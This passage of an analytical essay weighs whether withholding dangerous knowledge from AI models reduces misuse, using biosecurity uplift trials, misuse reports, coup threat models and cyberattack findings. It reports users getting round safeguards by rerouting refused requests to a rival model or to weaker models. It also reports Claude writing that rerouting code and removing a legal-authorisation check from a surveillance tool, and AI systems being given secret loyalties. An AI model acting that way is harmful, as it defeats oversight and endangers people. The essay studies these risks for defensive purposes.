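Knowledge that helps an attacker may help a defender too, and restricting it keeps it from both. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much disclosure helps each. It helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. It helps defenders more if they learn something new from it, if an effective remedy exists, and if they can put the remedy in place cheaply and widely.

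Disclosing a software flaw is usually the better choice, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw by themselves. The case for disclosure is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The case is weakest for research on enriching uranium, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

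Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI research would often resemble research on locks more than research on software, because the weaknesses it exposes can be hard to fix. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework leaves out every benefit of science except security, so it can't settle what to publish, and they present it as only one input to that decision.

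The framework was meant for publications, which can alert defenders as well as attackers. But when an AI answers a thief in private, the museum learns nothing unless the operator is watching. The museum's staff can ask the same question, but they have to think of it first. This would favor attackers somewhat, though much less in software, where defenders routinely search for their own weaknesses.

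This does not settle whether dangerous knowledge should be restricted in general. If defenders can act on the knowledge quickly and cheaply, keeping it out of an AI may leave people less safe. If there is no good defence, it is much easier to believe the premise that little of value is lost by withholding it.

### Compared with which world?

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and it is easy to choose one that makes the risk look small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from a world that already contains the riskiest models available. Each new model may look nearly harmless compared with existing models, even as the total risk rises. In the paper's invented example, nine successive models could each add 0.01 expected successes, raising the total from 0.01 to 0.10. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* adds that a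 developer could make any single increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety frameworks of at least six AI companies referred to risk relative to rivals' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, provided this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Williams and colleagues accept the intuition behind such clauses, but doubt that a company can judge a rival's model and safeguards well enough to use the clauses safely.

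The answer to the library objection concerns what AI adds to older sources, so its baseline is the world without modern AI. For an operator deciding whether to filter one model, the baseline also includes other companies' models. If misusers can get the same knowledge from those, the filter won't remove 80 percent of the uplift and may remove almost none. But if every operator reasons this way, none will filter, and the uplift will remain.

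Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same problem among researchers who argued that somebody else would soon publish their findings anyway. They advised each researcher to ignore that excuse and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" It is a good question for operators too, but the answer protects people only if other operators also act on it. One capable open-weight model that retains the knowledge could undo much of that protection.

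## Who would supply harmful goals?

Whether a filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on who would otherwise use the knowledge. People usually worry about a lone attacker with a grievance and no expertise, a fear that predates today's AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, gave a well-known account of it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different, because "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". These technologies also had what he called an amplifying factor, since an engineered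 organism, unlike a bomb, can make more of itself. The only realistic remedy he saw was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. That goes much further than knowledge restriction, which leaves people free to pursue the knowledge themselves.

One premise missing from the argument for restriction is that misusers lack only knowledge. If Joy was right that knowledge alone is enough, that premise holds. A quarter of a century later, his claim looks too strong, at least for biology. The materials have become much easier to get, but making a biological weapon still takes a great deal of expertise.

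### Motive and ability

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Joy's fear a clearer structure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may well want to kill many people but lacks the skill to release a plague. Amodei says a powerful AI could break this correlation by giving the loner the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint.

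He accepts that some people have had both. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski wasn't a molecular biologist. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds.

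None of them used a contagious agent. Aum did attempt biological weapons, and one of its members, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but the cult lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. This counts against the view that motive is what would-be attackers mainly lack, because Aum had plenty of motive, as well as an organisation and a trained member. It is hard to say how much of what the cult lacked an AI could have provided.

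Some invented numbers show which part of Amodei's argument matters most. Take a population of 10 million in which 1,000 people are able to carry out a mass killing of this kind and 1,000 want to. If ability and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.1

A negative correlation between motive and ability would lower the expected number of people with both from 0.1 to, say, 0.01. If an AI then gave everybody the ability, all 1,000 people with the motive would have both. Breaking the correlation would account for the rise from 0.01 to 0.1, and spreading the ability would account for the rise from 0.1 to 1,000. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether AI can make a rare ability common, and much less on whether experts are unusually peaceful.

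This helps Amodei, because his evidence for the correlation is thin. He mentions research suggesting that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against him. He replies that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will have great ability whatever the wider pattern is. That is fair for difficult attacks but works less well for bombings and shootings, which need little training. The reply also explains away only some of the contrary evidence, without showing that able people are less inclined to kill.

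### Would they use the help?

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that an attacker might never use an AI's help, even if that help would be useful in principle. A biological attack may infect the person who carries it out, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of careful work even with an AI explaining each step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

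He adds some support for the objection in a footnote. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, though no change in technology explains the shift. Killers seem to have copied one another. If so, the easiest way to kill many people won't automatically become the most popular. But imitation could also make things worse, since one notorious attack might inspire others.

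Amodei thinks all this is "very flimsy protection". A loner's motives can change for any reason or no reason. Terrorists with an ideology are often patient, as the hijackers of September 11 were. Advances in biology might eventually allow attacks on chosen groups, which would appeal to people who don't want to kill indiscriminately. And even if a motive is very rare, it only has to lead to an attack once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people and several years.

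The last part of his answer is a claim about probability. If *n* people each have a chance *p* of making a serious attempt in a given year, and they decide independently, then

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that 1,000 people have the motive and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of choosing biology and persisting with it. The chance of at least one attempt is about 10 percent in a year and 63 percent in ten years. If each person's annual chance is one in a million, the ten-year figure falls to about 1 percent. Amodei's point that it has to happen only once is alarming if the odds are 1 in 10,000 but much less so if they are one in a million, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

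Even a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which would justify considerable effort to prevent it. So Amodei's answer seems to rest more on how bad an attack could be than on anything known about the people who might attempt one. The same reasoning would support better defences against epidemics as much as filtering an AI's training data.

### Five cases in biology

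AI companies can see some of what their users are trying to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases involve biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, described the people as working scientists, and said it was not asserting that they intended harm.

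One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier that screens requests for dangerous biology blocked a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might help it spread or escape immune defences. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its users' location, and its developer set it up to use a rival company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

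Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The developer regained access within days. Claude then wrote much of the rerouting code, because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later write-ups of the virus research, which suggested that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The research could help identify a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous one. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with planning and data analysis. The research group probably already had samples of the virus.

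A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the applicant's laboratory had links to a state. The stated aim was to understand how such a virus could be weakened. The classifiers let the work through, although the same understanding could help someone who wanted to strengthen the virus.

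The other two projects involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher catalogued animal venoms and built a system for designing variations on them. The stated goals included new painkillers, though some compounds of this kind paralyse instead of relieving pain. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. Its classifiers had let most of the work through because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

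### What did the scientists want?

Nobody outside the projects seems to know their purpose. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". The headline is more definite about the purpose of the research than Anthropic was.

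The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, about the cases. Koblentz said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens already circulate somewhere and threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement isn't suspicious in itself either, since the United States military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge the cases, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and whether their country has an active weapons programme.

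Anthropic also worried about how much trouble the users took to hide. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but points out that scientists may just want the best tools for their work. His explanation seems stronger for the disguised locations, because anyone in a blocked country who wants to use Claude has to hide where they are. Hiding a location therefore does little to distinguish a weapons scientist from a vaccine scientist. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain this way, because it didn't help the users get around the block. It is still weak evidence of a weapons programme, since researchers can have commercial or official reasons for being vague.

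The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* draws a firmer conclusion from Anthropic's findings, that "we now have clear evidence that some actors will" try to misuse AI. This is true of the fraud, hacking and weapons engineering Anthropic also describes, but not clearly true of the biology cases.

A harmful goal may also come from someone who never uses the AI. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director before defecting to the United States, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. If a researcher who didn't know that purpose used an AI, an operator could question them at length, get honest answers, and still miss the harmful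 goal.

### The loner and the professional

The scientists in these cases have little in common with Amodei's loner. They have training, colleagues and laboratories, and at least one group probably had the virus it was studying. An AI would help them more by saving them time than by explaining their subject. Filtering out what a novice would need might therefore hardly affect them, and any filter broad enough to slow them down would also slow the people working on vaccines.

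The conventional weapons cases are similar, except that the purpose is plain. Anthropic found four groups using Claude to write software for weapons, and says they already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to work on a guided rocket. The cell test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. These people already had the goal, and used Claude because they were short of software engineers.

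This doesn't rule out unskilled attackers, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It expects its safeguards to stop most people who openly ask for help with a weapon, and it regards open malice as a sign of inexperience. A published case study would be unlikely to include a loner who asked a crude question and gave up when refused, or one who used an open-weight model at home, where no company could see the questions. Anthropic's hacking cases are more varied and do include lone individuals, who ran campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people.

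*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over a hundred national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The survey measures what well-informed people fear and doesn't show how many attackers there are.

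Counts of detected misuse don't show the rate of misuse among users in general either, because they depend on where a company looks and whom it can identify. Anthropic, for example, searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for harm, but Anthropic didn't say how many.

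The larger numbers come from crimes with more familiar motives. To make money, one studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on its dating apps. These personalities talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Other users in Anthropic's findings were pursuing espionage, propaganda and military advantage. Pinker's improbable villain, with a thirst for mass murder and a loyal team, doesn't describe this group well. Most of them needed no unusual hatred, and several were doing their jobs.

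### When the operator has the goal

So far the operator has worked against the misuser, watching for bad requests and closing accounts. Joy's essay also raises a different fear, that a tiny elite could control the machines and no longer need anybody else's work. He was first troubled by a passage imagining this future, which he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On the next page he learned that Kaczynski had written it.

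"Misuse" of AI could mean that people who are now weak gain the power to destroy, or that people who are already powerful gain much more power over everyone else. Amodei explains that where destruction is easier to cause than to prevent, it takes little power, so defenders have to worry about the many small groups that might try it. Seizing power means overcoming everyone else, so the most likely candidates are those who are already strong or have the best access to AI. He thinks the danger of a power seizure probably deserves substantially more worry than the danger of destruction.

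Amodei also ranks the candidates, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He has a stake in this ranking, since his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and he has campaigned against selling them chips. But he does include his own industry, arguing that AI companies train the best models, know the most about using them, and have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

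Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak a plan or work slowly. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit on repression. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to the seizure of power, including in established democracies. A coup has usually needed the cooperation, or at least the inaction, of a great many people. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, do without it:

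- A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which survive testing and take effect after a government or army has come to rely on them.
- A few people could keep exclusive access to the strongest AI, and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

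Making AI goalless might block some routes to a coup but leave exclusive access open. The first two routes need AI systems that act, and a secret loyalty is a goal, which a goalless AI wouldn't have. Exclusive access requires only good answers. A predictor that could predict which general would waver, which message would divide the opposition and which network was undefended would be very useful to a plotter, even if it had no preference about who won.

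If the AI only answers questions, the plotters would still need people or machines to carry out the plan. That may limit a government less, since it already has police and an army. Surveillance, for instance, is largely prediction. An AI could estimate who is likely to join a protest just by answering a factual question, and a security service could then act on the answer.

A case from Mali suggests that little prevents users from supplying harmful goals. A Claude subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used the model to design a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At the user's request, Claude removed a check for legal authorisation from the part that compiles a dossier on any chosen phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which interrupted the design work but did not affect the finished platform, which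 runs on local AI models. The agency had become an operator and could decide for itself what its system would do.

Coups may not be the most likely way to concentrate power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she was very worried about sudden seizures of power but also expected slower and messier changes to matter a lot. AI could make some people extremely rich, and they could use their wealth to gain other kinds of power. It could also affect how well everyone else understands what is happening. These changes might involve no crime and no single harmful request that an operator could refuse.

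### Who decides what is withheld?

Restricting an AI system's knowledge limits the people who have to use the system as it is, but not the operator, who controls the training and so chooses who goes without the knowledge. A company that filters biology out of its public model can train another model on unfiltered data or keep an earlier, unfiltered one. A government can order a company to hand over the unrestricted version, or it can build its own.

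Restricting the model that the public can use can reduce the risk of destruction by a loner while increasing the risk of domination by the operator. The first risk depends mainly on how capable a loner can become, and the second depends mainly on how far the operator is ahead of everyone else. Suppose an unrestricted model raises anyone's capability to 5 on some invented scale, while a restricted one raises it only to 3. If everybody has the unrestricted model, the most dangerous loner reaches 5 and the operator has no advantage. If the operator keeps that model and gives everyone else the restricted one, the loner reaches only 3, but the operator is two points ahead of everyone else.

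The size of the gap depends on what the operator withholds. Withholding only the most dangerous biology would do little to help it win elections or command armies, but withholding advanced hacking, persuasion or strategy would help it much more. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for knowledge that is useful for destruction and not much else, and restriction becomes more worrying as it extends to knowledge that gives its holder power.

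The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. Militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss them as something terrorists might make with a freely available AI. Ngo argued that focusing on states might reverse many conclusions. For example, one might want more open AI models because they help with defence. Restricting models does seem unlikely to stop a state, whose laboratories can hire virologists and don't depend on a public chatbot. But openness isn't necessarily safer overall, since a loner could use an open model too. The choice depends on whether states or loners are the greater threat, and on whether defenders could make good use of what they learned from open models.

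Restricting a model's knowledge can still constrain some people inside the organization that operates it. If a company has only a filtered model, an employee with a harmful aim can't get the missing knowledge by switching to an internal version that answers everything. Even the chief executive would have to order a new training run, which takes money, computing power and staff who may ask what it is for. The protection comes from those staff, and it disappears if they share the aim or if the executive can replace them with AI. Rules about who may train a model, and outsiders who can check that the rules are followed, would matter more here than the contents of the training data.

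A restriction that seriously hinders one person can therefore be optional for another. The aims and skill levels in this table are rough judgements.

| Who | Likely aim | Existing skill | Does restriction bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | Killing, revenge or notoriety | Usually low | Yes, unless another model or source has the knowledge |
| Terrorist group or cult | Mass killing for a cause | Mixed | Partly, since trained members may fill the gaps |
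| Fraudster | Money | Low to high | Hardly, since fraud uses ordinary knowledge |
| Scientist in a state programme | Research, perhaps for someone else's military purpose | High | Little, unless the restriction covers advanced research |
| Government with its own AI | Control or military advantage | High | No, since it chooses what the system learns |
| Leaders of an AI company | Profit or power | High | Only if others can stop them from training an unrestricted version |

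## How much does the AI's knowledge add to what a misuser can do?

Restricting what an AI knows protects people from an untrained attacker only if the AI would otherwise have made an attack more likely to succeed. Researchers have begun to test whether AI has this effect by giving it to some novices and not to others.

### How researchers measure uplift

The method comes from medical trials. Researchers recruit people with little relevant experience, assign them at random to two groups, and set both groups the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other only the internet. If *p*₁ is the share of the AI group that succeeds and *p*₀ the share of the internet group, then

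uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Many studies report the ratio *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀ instead. The second group still has search engines, textbooks and videos, so the comparison measures marginal risk.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as growing ordinary cells or producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. These tasks leave out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, like getting controlled materials and working in secret. Unlike attackers, volunteers take part for the pay and stop when the study ends, and few would spend years on the task. A trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a determined misuser would achieve.

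### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

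They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria, which biologists call molecular cloning
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring a quantity of RNA

The volunteers got safety training and a well-equipped laboratory, but no protocols or teacher. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The 76 people in the internet group could not use AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

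The main measure was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are about as consistent with the AI cutting people's chances of success to a quarter as with it multiplying them by two and a half.

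That interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI doesn't help.

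The smaller measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect.

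Between the second week and the eighth, volunteers in the AI group came to think the AI was helping them less, while those in the internet group became surer that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written answer can't.

The result surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat afterwards. He also warned that the trial tested one threat, a novice in a laboratory, at one moment in the development of AI. The result reflected both the models' abilities and the volunteers' skill at using them, and 40 percent of the AI group never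 uploaded a picture for the AI to examine.

### Why didn't the AI group do better?

The result had two obvious explanations. The AI may have given good advice that the volunteers lacked the manual skill to carry out, in which case better models might not change much, or the advice may have been bad.

The original figures for the cloning task seemed to support the first explanation. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA. Most people seemed to know what to do but failed at the lab work.

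Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. Many of the 56 had asked for several DNA fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Counting what people used in their last attempt gives a different picture of the 77 people in the AI group:

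| What happened in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people ever had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. Choosing the fragments takes no manual skill, since anyone can do it on a computer by comparing sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice about this and coped poorly with the vague or badly written questions that novices tend to ask. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most.

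With better advice, about 25 people might have succeeded at cloning instead of 12. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have received a workable plan and that 41 percent of them would have carried it out. It is probably too high, because the 29 who found a workable plan may also have been the most careful in the lab. Cloning was also one of three core tasks, so the number completing all three would have risen by less.

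The reanalysis therefore weakens the reassuring reading of the trial, but it does not show that a new trial would come out differently. Failures that seemed to come from participants' lack of manual skill were partly due to the limits of mid-2025 models. If anyone who asks can now get correct advice on fragments, the AI group should gain an advantage at that step that it largely lacked in 2025. Whether the advantage would last through the remaining steps is unknown, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Righetti has called for one every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

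### Tasks at a computer

Novices gain much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight tests. Some were multiple-choice questions about handling viruses, and others required writing code or designing something over many hours. Ten participants had no scientific training and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one task, either with AI or without it.

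The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the test sets also had results from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result shows that a novice with AI can give better answers than a virologist who is short of time, not that the novice knows more.

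The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices apparently lost some of what the AI offered by asking poor questions or overruling good answers. Safeguards mattered less than one might expect, as nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, which leaves the novices wrong five times out of six. (These rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4 rather than 4.16.) The criticism is fair, but the questions were hard even for specialists, and someone planning an attack needs answers to a few particular questions rather than a random sample, and can check those answers against several models.

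Anthropic has run smaller trials on a task closer to misuse. In 2025 it asked novices, usually eight to ten per trial, to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, with or without its models. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But Anthropic said of its early 2025 results that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. In a 2026 trial with biologists who had doctorates, AI raised the average score for such plans from 0.37 to 0.64 out of 1, but none of the plans was fully viable.

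The difference between the two kinds of trial matters for the choice between safeguards. In the earlier worked example, a filter on the training data beat a later check on attempts only if the AI accounted for more than 62.5 percent of successes. If *r* is the ratio between the two groups' success rates, that share is

*s* = 1 − 1/*r*

The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, 1.42, makes *s* about 30 percent, and the top of its range, 2.62, makes it 62 percent. The check would be the better safeguard at either value, though only barely at 62 percent. The computer study's ratios of 3.4 and 4.16 give 71 and 76 percent, which would make the filter better. Neither study measured anyone's chance of carrying out an attack, so these figures can't settle which safeguard is better, but they show how much the answer depends on whether an attack resembles an exam or a laboratory project.

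### Is practical skill the real barrier?

People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger usually point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. If biology depends heavily on such knowledge, a goalless AI could answer every question correctly and still leave a novice unable to make anything.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Using a pipette or keeping a workspace sterile takes days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one. Following a protocol in the right order, or recognising a common failure such as contamination, takes weeks to months. Adapting a protocol to local conditions can take months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and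 colleagues accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological harm doesn't require it.

They add that many people have the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms. Some "tacit" knowledge is also unwritten only because experts seldom bother to explain it, and an AI that has read thousands of laboratory forums might be able to explain it too.

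The Active Site trial offers SecureBio some support. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture with no mentor and no AI, although biologists had expected it to be difficult for beginners because people normally learn it from a mentor.

The best opposing argument starts from the same trial. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and the project was divided into separate tasks, some of them simplified, yet about 94 percent failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. SecureBio's students and competitors mostly had teachers and colleagues, whom an attacker working in secret would lack. Aum Shinrikyo also failed, even with a trained virologist. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina and her colleague Claire Dillavou argue that AI mainly helps people acquire knowledge faster. Someone still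 has to grow, modify and handle the organism, and they expect that to be true for the foreseeable future.

Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Expert judgement is still a weak point for the 2026 models. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They showed AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria for a good answer. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often corrected them, which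 suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but failed to see that it applied.

Both sides can be right, because each basic skill may be easy to learn while the combination remains hard. Suppose a project needs five skills, and a novice has an independent 70 percent chance of mastering each. The chance of mastering all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, which helps explain how people could do well at cell culture but badly overall. But if an AI raises each chance from 70 to 80 percent, the chance of mastering all five nearly doubles, to 33 percent. The more skills a project needs, the less likely a novice is to master them all, but the more a little help with each skill multiplies that chance.

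The main disagreement is about what skills the simplest harmful project requires. If routine skills are enough, weeks of practice will remove most of the barrier, and the remaining protection is that few people have both the motive and the patience. If the project needs expert judgement, that takes years to acquire, and today's AI lowers the barrier only a little. SecureBio can hardly publish a detailed demonstration of its claim, so outsiders have to take part of it on trust. The claim seems plausible for crude attacks with toxins or common germs, but much less plausible for attacks that cause an epidemic.

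Success in the laboratory is also only one part of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They evidently expected other obstacles, such as a lack of people who want to try, to keep the risk from rising as much as the success rate.

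### Cyberattacks

Unlike laboratory work, hacking happens almost entirely on a computer, so an AI connected to the right tools can do it without a person's physical help.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found that attackers were using scaffolding for running intrusions, which security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. The attackers combined these programs with cheap open-weight models, or with other models they accessed through illicit resellers.

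According to the NCSC, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and a typical attacker could already get the tools the AI agents used. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten password key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be quieter.

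NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing what they want. This is similar to the reply about human goals.

A week after its November warning, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The network's designers had followed many standard security practices and hadn't planted a way in. The models found one without human help, though AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking.

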